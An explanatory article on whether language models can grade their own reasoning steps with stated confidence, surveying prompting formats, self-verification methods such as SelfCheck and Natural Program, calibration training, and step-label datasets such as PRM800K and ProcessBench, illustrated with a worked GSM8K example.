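# Language models grading their own reasoning steps with verbalized confidence

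## Reasoning steps, self-grading and stated confidence

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When it solves a problem that takes several steps, such as an arithmetic word problem, it usually writes out the steps before giving an answer. A user or another program can then ask the model how likely each step is to be correct. The reply may be a percentage, a word such as "high", or a plain "correct" or "incorrect". Search programs use these grades to decide which partial solutions to extend or drop, and readers can use them to decide how far to trust a result. Both uses require the grades to correlate with whether the steps are correct.

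### How a model writes a solution

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation starts again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so that two runs on the same problem can produce different solutions. A setting called temperature, written T, controls how random the draw is. If token i has probability p_i at temperature 1, then at temperature T it has probability

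$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At a temperature of T = 0.5 these become 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps, written in ordinary language, that leads to an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) obtained such chains by placing eight worked solutions before the question. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. At that time, the gain appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) later noted that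 an instruction as simple as "Let's think step by step" can replace the worked solutions. Current reasoning models write long chains by default because their developers train them to.

A step is one unit of such a solution that can be judged separately, for example a sentence, an equation or a line of code. The whole sequence of steps is the trace, and the problem together with the steps written so far is the prefix. Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, write the probability of a trace R with steps s¹ to sᵀ, given a problem x, as a product over steps (here the superscript T is the number of steps, not the temperature):

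$$P(R \mid x) = \prod_t P(s^t \mid x, s^{1:t-1})$$

Each factor depends on all the earlier steps, so the model uses a wrong step as input when it produces the next one. Even a low error rate adds up over many steps. If each step has a 95% chance of being right when everything before it is right, a ten-step trace has about a 60% chance of containing no error.

Models sometimes recover from a reasoning error, but not often. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, collected 2,017 traces with a confirmed error from four models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters). Only 231 of the traces, about 11%, still reached the right answer. All 2,017 came from problems that the same model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so lack of ability alone does not explain the failures.

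Many failed solutions are nearly right. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces by LaMDA 137B that ended in a wrong answer and found that 46% needed only a minor repair, such as correcting a calculation or adding one missing step. Of 50 traces with a right answer, two reached it by coincidence. Grading only the final answer doesn't show where a failed solution needs repair, and it marks the two coincidental solutions as correct.

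A model's own past errors, left in its context, can also make further errors more likely, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. Hiding all but the most recent turns from Gemma3 12B improved its performance on a task where the older turns were not needed. Prompting models to check themselves did not fully remove the effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises tests of Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on dictionary lookups and running sums. In these tests, self-conditioning appeared regardless of model size but disappeared in "thinking mode", in which the model reasons at length before it replies.

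### Two solutions to one problem

One GSM8K problem serves as the example throughout. Grace weighs 125 pounds, and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times as much. What do they weigh together? Xie and colleagues show two solutions by Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, each a short Python program. The first program multiplies 125 by 4 and subtracts 2, which gives 498 for Alex and 623 for the pair. The second wrongly answers 627. The table shows the second program's five lines, with two grades for each. The percentages are invented to show what a useful set of grades might look like.

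| Line of the program | Value | Step confidence | Trajectory confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grace_weight = 125` | 125 | 99% | 99% |
| `alex_weight = 2` | 2 | 60% | 59% |
| `weight_multiplier = 4` | 4 | 95% | 57% |
| `alex_total = alex_weight + weight_multiplier * grace_weight` | 502 | 5% | 3% |
| `answer = grace_weight + alex_total` | 627 | 97% | 3% |

Step confidence is the model's stated probability that a given step is correct. Trajectory confidence is its stated probability that every step so far is correct, so it should not rise from one step to the next. Theron prompts the model for both numbers after each step.

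The distinction matters for the last line, which is right to add Grace's weight to Alex's but inherits a wrong value for Alex. Xie and colleagues give Codex worked grading examples in which such a line is marked correct, with a note that its value is wrong. The second line is harder to judge. It wrongly names the number 2 as Alex's weight, which would have been harmless if a later line had subtracted the 2, but the fourth line adds it. The first error is therefore line two or line four, depending on the rule for judging steps.

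Theron drew eight solutions per problem at temperature 0.7 and kept the problems on which between 15% and 85% of a model's usable solutions were right. This mix of right and wrong solutions makes it possible to compare the grades on a wrong step with those on a sound step at the same point in the same problem. Without that comparison, low grades on wrong steps might only mean that hard problems get low grades.

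### Who does the grading

In self-evaluation, the model that wrote a step also grades it, though the prompt may differ. Xie and colleagues had Codex write a line under one prompt, then used another prompt to ask it whether the line was "(A) Correct" or "(B) Incorrect". The grade is the probability Codex gives to "A". A beam search, which carries several partial solutions forward at once, uses that grade to choose among them.

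An external verifier checks the reasoning using something other than the model itself, such as another model, a program, a proof checker, a reference answer or a person. Which mistakes it can catch depends on which of these it uses. The Python interpreter runs the faulty program without an error, because 2 + 4 × 125 is 502 and the mistake is in the reading of the problem. A reference answer of 623 shows that the result is wrong but not where the mistake is. Another model can read the problem afresh. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the same five lines three times and averaged the grades. GPT-4 graded the faulty fourth line lower than Codex had and the last line higher, which correctly places the mistake in the fourth line. However, its three grades for that line varied widely, and this is a single example.

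A process reward model is an external verifier that developers train to score each step, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the complete solution. This training requires many labelled steps, and human labelling is slow and expensive. Math-Shepherd, one of the methods that Theron reviews, labels a step automatically by completing the solution many times from that step and counting how often the completions reach the right answer. Much of the appeal of self-evaluation is that it needs no separate grader and little or no labelled data. However, whatever led Codex to add the 2 may also lead it to grade that step as correct.

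Verbalized confidence is the number or word a model writes to rate its confidence in a step. It is different from the probabilities the model assigned to the step's tokens, which depend on the step's wording as well as on whether its content is right.

### Two starting points from 2022

Two papers published within months of each other set the pattern for later work. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to write a confidence level, such as "61%", after its answer. They argued for using words rather than token probabilities because a claim can be phrased in many ways, so each phrasing can have a low probability even when the claim is nearly certain.

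Lin and colleagues built a test suite, CalibratedMath, from 21 kinds of arithmetic task. For every sub-task in the training set, they measured how often GPT-3 answered correctly and used that rate as the target confidence. This produced about 10,000 training examples, all additions, subtractions and similar problems. Each label describes a kind of question rather than an individual answer, so they acknowledge that the method could assign low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100" because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

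GPT-3 learned to state a confidence that held up on one kind of unfamiliar question but was no better than a fixed number on another. The score was the mean squared difference between each method's probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), in percentage terms, so lower is better. On questions with several acceptable answers, such as naming a prime below some number, stated confidence scored 22.0. The probability of the answer's own tokens scored 37.4, and a version of GPT-3 trained to put a probability on the word "True" after its answer scored 33.7. On multiplication and division, stated confidence scored 15.5, which was worse than the two alternatives (10.4 and 11.7) and about the same as a constant guess fixed in advance from the training set (15.3).

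The wording of the confidence labels mattered little. When Lin and colleagues replaced "lowest" through "highest" with arbitrary first names such as "john" and "sam", the results improved very slightly. GPT-3 could learn what the labels meant in this task from the training.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) left out the training. Working at the AI company Anthropic with models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, they sampled an answer at temperature 1, showed the model the question and that answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the option "True". Unlike verbalized confidence, it doesn't require the model to write a number, but the experimenter needs access to token probabilities. The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, sentence completion, programming and GSM8K.

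With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated, meaning it did not match the share of answers that were right. Typical values were close to 50%. Adding twenty worked examples improved calibration considerably but did much less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Still, the 52-billion-parameter model's answers with P(True) above 0.5 were correct far more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Showing the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them also helped, though less for the long answers in programming and GSM8K.

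Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's own answers were harder for it to judge than options written by people. They suggested that these answers may lie close to the model's own boundary between valid and invalid, or that the model may be overconfident about them. They also noted that a language model has no explicit way to tell which tokens in its context it wrote itself. Nearly all their experiments used pretrained models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. In a quick test on models with that further training, calibration looked very poor until the researchers raised the temperature of the output probabilities to 2.5.

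### From answers to steps

Neither paper had a model grade individual reasoning steps. On GSM8K, Kadavath and colleagues asked for one verdict on each whole written solution, and in Lin and colleagues' study, GPT-3 wrote no reasoning.

Much recent work keeps to that format. *EpiCaR* (2026) asks a model whether its answer is correct and divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which is P(True) with small changes. The prompts in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) ask for reasoning, then an answer, then a single confidence, given as a decimal between 0 and 1, a digit from 0 to 9, or "low", "medium" or "high". *CALIBER* (2026) collects one confidence before the reasoning and another after it, both for the whole solution. None of these scores would identify the fourth line of the faulty program.

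*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines individual steps, but it measures whether the wording of a step sounds as certain as the model's internal signals suggest, so a step can score well and still be wrong. Theron's experiments compare stated confidence with whether the step is correct. Like much of the direct evidence on steps, they use models of 7 to 15 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and the results may not hold for larger models.

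Research on step grades examines whether a model's stated confidence in its steps is calibrated and whether the model can catch its own errors without an external verifier. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the steps graded at 90% are right. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it writes "95%" after every step and 95% of its steps are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its faulty steps get the same grade as its sound ones. A model that gave every sound step 40% and every faulty step 30% would be badly calibrated, even though every error could be identified by its lower grade.

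## Ways to ask a model for a grade on a step

The grade a model gives a step depends on the wording of the request and the text already in its context. Some methods ask directly for a number, a word, or a yes or no. Others make the model do some work first, such as solving the step again, and derive the grade from the result.

### Asking directly

The table gives a prompt for each of four common formats, applied to the faulty program for Grace and Alex.

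| Format | Example prompt | What the grade depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Number after each step | "Solve the problem line by line. After each line, write the chance, from 0% to 100%, that the line is correct." | The problem, the lines so far and the earlier grades |
| Second pass over a finished trace | "Here are a problem and a five-line solution. Give the chance that each line is correct." | The problem and all five lines, including later ones |
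| Yes/no question | "Here are a problem and the first four lines of a solution. Is line four correct? Answer yes or no." | The problem and whichever lines the prompt includes |
| Confidence words | "After each line, write low, medium or high to show how likely it is to be correct." | The same text as a number in the same position |

Asking for a number after each step takes the least computation, because the model solves and grades in one pass. However, each grade stays in the model's context and may affect later steps. If the model writes "5%" after the fourth line, for example, that may change what it writes in the fifth. Grading in a second pass takes more computation, but it leaves the solution unchanged and lets the model use later lines as evidence. Line two might get 60% during solving but 20% in the second pass, once the model has seen the 2 added in line four.

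*CALIBER* formalises the effect of position for whole answers. Let x be the problem, z the reasoning and ŷ the answer, and let c equal 1 if the answer is right. Numbers written before and after the reasoning then estimate two separate quantities:

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c=1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

A model can state its confidence before or after it writes a solution. Confidence stated before is an average over all the solutions the model might write, while confidence stated after concerns the one it did write, so the two can differ without either being wrong. Likewise, a number placed before line four would estimate the model's chance of getting that line right, while one placed after it would grade the line itself.

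A yes/no question turns token probabilities into a grade. Written as a formula, the version of P(True) in *EpiCaR* is:

$$\text{grade} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

Suppose the model is asked about line four and gives "no" a probability of 0.54 and "yes" 0.06, with the remaining 0.40 spread over other openings such as "The". The grade is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which is 0.06 / 0.60, or 10%. This division removes the effect of the other openings. If "yes" and "no" had a combined probability of only 0.003, the formula would still give a grade, but it would be based on a tiny part of the model's prediction.

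The question can cover one line or the whole solution. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, compared a single question about the whole reasoning with a separate question about each statement. In the second version, they averaged the grades C over the T statements r₁ to r_T:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(r_t \mid x, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1})$$

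Averaging step confidences can hide a single bad step. The average in the earlier table is 71%, even though the fourth line has only 5%. Jang and colleagues used each version, separate questions and a single question, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer solutions that it had graded highly. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 88.5% with separate questions and to 86.8% with the single question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 32.4% to 34.1% with separate questions and to 35.5% with the single question. These are accuracies of final answers after training, so they don't settle which version grades steps better.

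### How the scale changes the numbers

Decimals can be compared directly with observed accuracy, but confidence words and digits have to be converted first. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* counts "low" as 0.25, "medium" as 0.50 and "high" as 0.75, and divides digits from 0 to 9 by nine.

A fine-grained scale helps little if the model uses only a few of its values. In one study, researchers sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a large set of maths problems. The models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5, and they gave mostly high values even to wrong answers. The researchers call this starting distribution the confidence prior.

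The prior also limits what later training can change. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and a reward makes the better ones more likely. One such method, RLCR, uses the reward z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is now the stated confidence. A model that almost never writes "0.30" almost never receives a reward for writing it. The study expresses this as a gradient, the direction and size of the training update:

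$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i (u_i - J)$$

Here π_i is the probability of writing confidence value i, η_i is the score from which the model computes that probability, u_i is the expected calibration reward for that value, and J is the average of this reward over all values. If one value has 98% of the probability, the magnitudes of the gradients add up to at most 0.04.

To widen the prior, the researchers added CalibSFT, a stage of training on examples, before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers per question from Qwen3-8B and replaced the confidence in each with a target, the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.80 and its wrong ones 0.30. The training set had the same number of examples for each target value.

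The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after RLCR, first without CalibSFT and then with it. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and the share of right answers. AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half.

| Scale | Calibration error, maths | AUROC, maths | Calibration error, other reasoning | AUROC, other reasoning |
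|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | 17.7 → 15.9 | 0.74 → 0.80 | 24.1 → 20.3 | 0.64 → 0.68 |
| Digits 0 to 9 | 14.7 → 14.1 | 0.79 → 0.84 | 26.3 → 16.7 | 0.67 → 0.69 |
| Decimals in steps of 0.05 | 14.1 → 12.1 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 32.8 → 19.3 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Decimals in steps of 0.01 | 14.1 → 8.6 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 32.8 → 18.2 | 0.69 → 0.71 |

Decimals separated right from wrong answers better than words on both kinds of task. Without CalibSFT, however, words had the highest calibration error on maths and the lowest on other reasoning. The rule for converting words to numbers, which counts "high" as about 75%, probably explains part of this. On the other reasoning tasks, only about 44% of the answers were right, so a model that always wrote "high" would be 31 points too high, and one that always wrote "0.99" would be 55 points too high. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, where about 95% were right,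 always writing "high" would be 20 points too low and always writing "0.99" only 4 points too high.

The prompt for words explained all three words, the prompt for digits explained 0 and 9, and the prompt for decimals gave only the range, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the scale from that of the wording. It also concerns confidence in final answers after training, so it is only a rough guide to how an untrained model would grade steps.

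### Three meanings of confidence in a step

"Is line five correct?" can mean several things. Let V_t stand for "step t is right about the problem", and s_t for the text of that step. Then there are three probabilities a grader might report:

- Local confidence is P(V_t | x, s_t), the chance that the step is right, judged from the problem and the step alone.
- Conditional confidence is P(V_t | x, s₁ … s_t, V₁ … V_{t−1}), the chance that the step is right if all earlier steps are.
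- Cumulative confidence is P(V₁ … V_t | x, s₁ … s_t), which is another name for trajectory confidence.

The last line of the faulty program, `answer = grace_weight + alex_total`, can get three different grades depending on the prompt. A grader with only the problem and this line has to guess whether `alex_total` holds the right value, and might give 85%. If the prompt tells the grader to assume the first four lines are correct, it only has to check the addition, and 97% is reasonable. If it has to grade all five lines together, a good grader detects the error in line four and gives 3%. Showing the value 627 next to the line would also lower the local confidence, because the grader could compare it with its own solution.

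The step confidences in the earlier table are conditional, so only the faulty line has a very low grade. Multiplying conditional confidences gives the cumulative confidence. The product of the five is 2.7%, which rounds to the 3% shown for the last line. The confidences a model states don't necessarily follow this rule.

A prompt for a conditional grade must state that the earlier steps count as right, not just include them. Jang and colleagues' formula, for example, puts the earlier statements in the model's context but does not specify whether the model should assume they are true. A model that detects an error in line four could then reasonably mark line five right or wrong.

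### Making the model work before it grades

Asking GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023, directly whether a whole solution was correct worked badly. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* with 50 sound and 50 flawed solutions from each of six datasets. The model accepted 97% of the sound solutions but rejected only 7% of the flawed ones, for an average accuracy of 52%, barely better than guessing.

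*SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) suggests three reasons why checking a step is hard for a model. The model has to understand the step, find the relevant context and judge correctness all at once. Checking is also rarer than solving in the text models learn from, and a model's mistakes in checking are likely to resemble its mistakes in solving. *SelfCheck* therefore splits the task into smaller parts.

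#### Checking a step against its cited premises

Ling and colleagues' method has the model write its solution in a format called Natural Program. The model first lists the facts and the question with numbers:

- #1: Grace weighs 125 pounds.
- #2: Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times as much as Grace.
- #3: What do they weigh together?

The model writes steps that cite the statements they use, for instance "#4 (by #1, #2): Alex weighs 2 + 4 × 125 = 502 pounds". To check this step, the model gets a new prompt containing only #1, #2 and #4, along with one worked example of checking, and answers yes or no. It answers three times, and the majority answer is used. Step #4 should fail. A fifth step that adds 125 and 502 should pass, because the check assumes #4 is correct. A solution passes only if all its steps do, and the final answer is the most common one among the solutions that pass.

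With this method, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 85% of sound solutions and rejected 54% of flawed ones, an average of 69%. On GSM8K, both figures were 84%. The 69% average is not fully comparable with the 52%, because the two tests used solutions in different formats. A closer comparison kept the format the same but gave the model every earlier statement instead of only the cited ones, and the average fell to 57%. Without the worked example, the average was 53%.

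The method rejected only 6% of flawed solutions on a task that involved joining the last letters of several words. Ling and colleagues suspect that this is because each step in that task depends on all the previous ones, so none can be left out. The method also missed an error in which GPT-3.5-turbo read "pennies" as a unit of money when the question meant coins.

Filtering out the rejected solutions slightly lowered the accuracy of final answers, partly because some of them had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. In one, a step subtracted April's shortfall in rain from March's total but cited only the shortfall. Whether this omission counts as an error depends on whether the aim is a right answer or a sound argument.

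#### Solving the step again

SelfCheck, Miao and colleagues' method, works on ordinary step-by-step solutions and needs no worked examples. For each step it makes four separate requests to the model. Applied to the fourth line of the faulty program, they would go like this:

1. Target extraction: given the problem and the lines so far, the model describes the purpose of line four in a sentence, such as "It calculates Alex's weight."
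2. Information collection: the model picks out the facts and earlier lines that line four relies on, here the sentence about Alex and the line with Grace's weight.
3. Step regeneration: given only the purpose and the collected information, the model does the calculation itself and gets 4 × 125 − 2 = 498.
4. Result comparison: the model compares 498 with 502 and reports whether the new result supports, contradicts or is not directly related to the original.

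The third request leaves out the original step so that the model cannot copy it. But if the model also picks out `alex_weight = 2` in response to the second request, the misleading label still carries over into the new calculation.

SelfCheck turns the verdicts into one score for the solution, where n₋ is the number of contradictions and n₀ the number of "not directly related" verdicts:

$$w = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\,n_- + 0.3\,n_0}}$$

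A solution scores 1 if the checks find no contradictions or unrelated results. One contradiction lowers the score to 0.54, and one unrelated result lowers it to 0.85. Supporting verdicts don't count, because otherwise long solutions would score higher just for having more steps. Miao and colleagues used the same constants for every dataset, so a score of 0.54 doesn't necessarily mean a 54% chance of being right. They mainly used the scores to weight votes when choosing an answer from several solutions.

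The SelfCheck paper compares its method with simpler prompts on 100 questions from MathQA, a multiple-choice maths dataset, using GPT-3.5 as both solver and checker. Each score is the average of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, so it measures verdicts on whole solutions, even when the prompt checks individual steps.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One question about the whole solution | 55.0% |
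| One direct question per step | 57.2% |
| Collect the relevant information, then look for errors | 63.1% |
| The same, with one worked example | 64.2% |
| SelfCheck | 66.7% |

Much of the improvement came from narrowing the context, as it had with Natural Program. Redoing the step added a few more points, but a gain that small on 100 questions is weak evidence that it helps.

In a separate test with two solutions per question, weighting the votes by SelfCheck's scores raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on MathQA from 59.2% to 64.6%. When GPT-4 checked its own solutions, accuracy rose by 2.6 points on MathQA but did not improve on GSM8K (87.1% before, 86.9% after). Having the weaker GPT-3.5 check GPT-4's solutions raised GSM8K accuracy to 88.1%. Miao and colleagues think this is because two different models make less similar mistakes, but GPT-3.5 is also an external verifier in this setup.

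#### Working backwards from the answer

Backward checking tests a final answer by using it to recover information given in the question. In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) have the model produce several candidate answers. The model rewrites the question and each candidate as a statement, which becomes a new condition. The method then hides one of the original conditions and asks the model to work it out. It selects the candidate whose predictions best match the hidden values. For questions without numbers, the model instead judges whether all the conditions, including the new one, can be true together.

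For Grace and Alex, the prompt could hide the 2: "Grace weighs 125 pounds, and Alex weighs x pounds less than 4 times as much. Together they weigh 627 pounds. What is x?" Solving 125 + 500 − x = 627 gives x = −2, which doesn't match the hidden 2. The correct total, 623, gives x = 2. The check detects that 627 is wrong but doesn't locate the error in line four, so it grades answers rather than steps.

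Miao and colleagues note that the method assumes a correct answer is enough to recover every fact in the question, which is often untrue. They describe its reported accuracy as similar to that of a majority vote among sampled answers. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023) hides each number in turn, so this problem gives three backward questions, about 125, 2 and 4. It also adds the candidate answer with a fixed template, because Weng and colleagues' rewriting step can introduce mistakes. It then combines the backward results with the probabilities from ordinary solving.

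Working backwards doesn't catch a misreading that the model repeats. If the model again treats "2 pounds less" as an addition, its equation is 125 + 500 + x = 627. The solution is x = 2, which matches the number in the problem, so the wrong answer passes the check.

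## Deciding whether a step is correct

To test whether step grades are calibrated, researchers first need a label that marks each step as correct or incorrect. "Correct" has at least three meanings here, and a step can meet one and fail another:

- A step is valid if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, even if an earlier step is wrong.
- A step is true if what it states about the problem is right, however the model arrived at it.
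- A step is viable if a solution can continue from it to the right answer without revising anything already written.

A right final answer doesn't show that the steps behind it are valid or true. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that one wrong step can still cause harm when people use a reasoning trace for debugging or teaching, or when an agent acts on it.

### Hard cases

In an example from *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024), a model had to calculate 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y for x = 51,290 and y = 90,718. It wrote 153,770, then 181,436, then 335,206. The first number is 100 too low. The second step is valid and true, but it isn't viable, because any solution that keeps the first number ends with the wrong total. The third step is valid because it adds the first two numbers correctly, but its result is false because the first number is wrong.

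A step can also be true and contribute nothing. A line `people = 2` in the program for Grace and Alex would be valid, true and viable, but the calculation doesn't need it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had labellers sort steps into positive, neutral and negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and everything else is negative. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses a similar scale, with "OK" for a correct but redundant step and "GOOD" for one that helps. Both scales mix correctness with ease of checking, so a true step that takes a long calculation to verify can be labelled negative or "BAD". A model that gave such a step 99% confidence would look overconfident even though the step is right.

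Labelling schemes also differ in how they treat the steps after an error. Suppose a sixth line in the faulty program corrected Alex's weight to 498. Under the *VersaPRM* rubric, this line can be "GOOD", because a good step may correct an earlier mistake. The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) looked for the first "significant error" and marked everything after it as incorrect, which would include this line. In the labels for *BioPRM* (2026), a study of biological protocols, an early error does not automatically make the later steps wrong.

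The table applies the three meanings to the faulty program itself.

| Line | Valid | True | Viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grace_weight = 125` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `alex_weight = 2` | Arguable | No, if the name is a claim about Alex | Yes |
| `weight_multiplier = 4` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `alex_total = …` (502) | No | No | No |
| `answer = …` (627) | Yes | No | No |

*AutoPRM* takes its definition of a significant error from earlier work by Uesato and colleagues. A step counts as one if its reasoning is incorrect or if the correct solution can't be reached without revising it. The solution can still be reached without revising line two, so that line is an error only if the labeller reads `alex_weight` as a statement about Alex rather than a badly chosen name for a number.

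The choice of which steps to count as wrong can reverse the result of a calibration test. If only line four is wrong, 80% of the program's five steps are correct. If every step from the first error onwards counts as wrong, 60% are correct when that error is at line four and 20% when it is at line two. The invented step confidences for this program average 71%, which is too low for the first count and too high for the other two.

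### Labels from people

PRM800K, released by Lightman and colleagues, is the best-known collection of human step labels. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 to write one step per line, then used that one model to generate all the solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Labellers saw the right final answer but no reference solution, because a reference might have biased them towards one approach. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. After filtering, the dataset held about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

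PRM800K is a poor guide to how often a model's steps are normally right because of how its solutions were chosen and labelled. In the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, labellers stopped at the first negative step, so later steps have no labels. The researchers also chose mostly solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current reward model. Only 13% of the second-phase solutions ended in a right answer, and 74% of the labelled steps were correct. These choices made sense for training a reward model, because the most useful examples are mistakes that the model still scores highly. A grader that is well calibrated on ordinary solutions could look overconfident on this selection.

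*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labels only the first error in each solution, because people can reasonably disagree about whether the steps after it are correct. For example, if one step calculates x = 2 when x should be 3, the later algebra may be valid but use the wrong value. The benchmark contains 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to problems from four datasets. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical knowledge marked the first error or reported that there was none. Unlike the PRM800K labellers, they had reference solutions, because even experts hesitated when they were unsure how to solve an olympiad problem.

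Three experts first judged each solution. If they disagreed, more experts joined until three gave the same result. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution if no three of five experts agreed, which happened for about 30% of solutions. The agreement figures in the table cover only the solutions they kept, so agreement on the full set was lower.

| Source of problems | First three experts agreed: flawed solutions | First three experts agreed: sound solutions | Right-answer solutions that contain an error |
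|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

On grade-school problems, solutions with right answers almost always had sound steps. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets, about half of the solutions with right answers contained an error, so labels inferred from the final answer become less reliable as problems get harder. Human labels also become less reliable. For more than half of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the first three experts did not agree on where the error was.

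Two studies can also report different calibration for the same model if they divide solutions into steps differently. If a solution has five steps and one is invalid, 80% of its steps are correct, but if the same text is divided into ten steps and one is invalid, 90% are correct. Some of the original solutions had many short paragraphs and others had a few long ones, so Zheng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to divide them more evenly.

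More recent benchmarks cover harder mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) contains human labels for every step, including those after the first error. According to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), it has 200 proofs that frontier models wrote for 80 olympiad-level and Putnam problems. It tests a verifier on each step, on the whole response and on the position of the first error. The whole-response test is the least strict, since a verifier passes even if it rejects a flawed proof because of the wrong step. *Pseudo-Formalization* also uses ArxivMathGradingBench, which extends the test to papers and counts the errors a verifier finds rather than the steps it judges correctly. A list of errors can be used to test error detection, but measuring calibration also requires knowing which steps are right.

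### Labels from sampled continuations

A program can produce labels without human judgement by testing whether a step is viable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They cut a solution off after step i and have a language model, the completer, finish it N times. If a₁ to a_N are the resulting answers and a* is the right one, the step gets one of two labels:

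$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for some } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The hard label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds, and the soft label is the fraction that succeed. Suppose a completer continues the faulty program eight times after line two, and five of the completions subtract the 2 and reach 623. Line two then gets a soft label of 0.625 and a hard label of 1. If no completion after line four reaches 623, line four gets 0 for both labels and is marked as the first error. If the completer always repeated the misreading, line two would also get 0 for both labels and would be marked as the first error instead.

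Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, using LLemma-7B to generate eight completions per step. To check the method, they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. When a fine-tuned LLaMA2-70B generated four completions per step, 86% of the hard labels were correct. More completions made the hard labels less accurate, which they attribute to false positives.

A step gets a hard label of 1 if at least one of N completions from it reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a step is wrong, but each completion has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer anyway, by luck or by repairing the error. The chance that the step is labeled 1 is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is 34% for four completions, 57% for eight and 97% for 32. Hard problems produce the opposite mistake. If completions from a sound step succeed only 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight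 completions fail and the step is labeled 0.

Labelling every step this way takes a lot of compute. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how a related method, OmegaPRM, reduces this work by using binary search to find the first error. The program tests the middle step and continues with the second half if some completions succeed, or the first half if none do. A 16-step solution needs about four tests instead of 16. The search works only if completions can succeed from every prefix before the error and always fail from every prefix after it, so a repaired error or an unlucky set of completions can send it to the wrong half.

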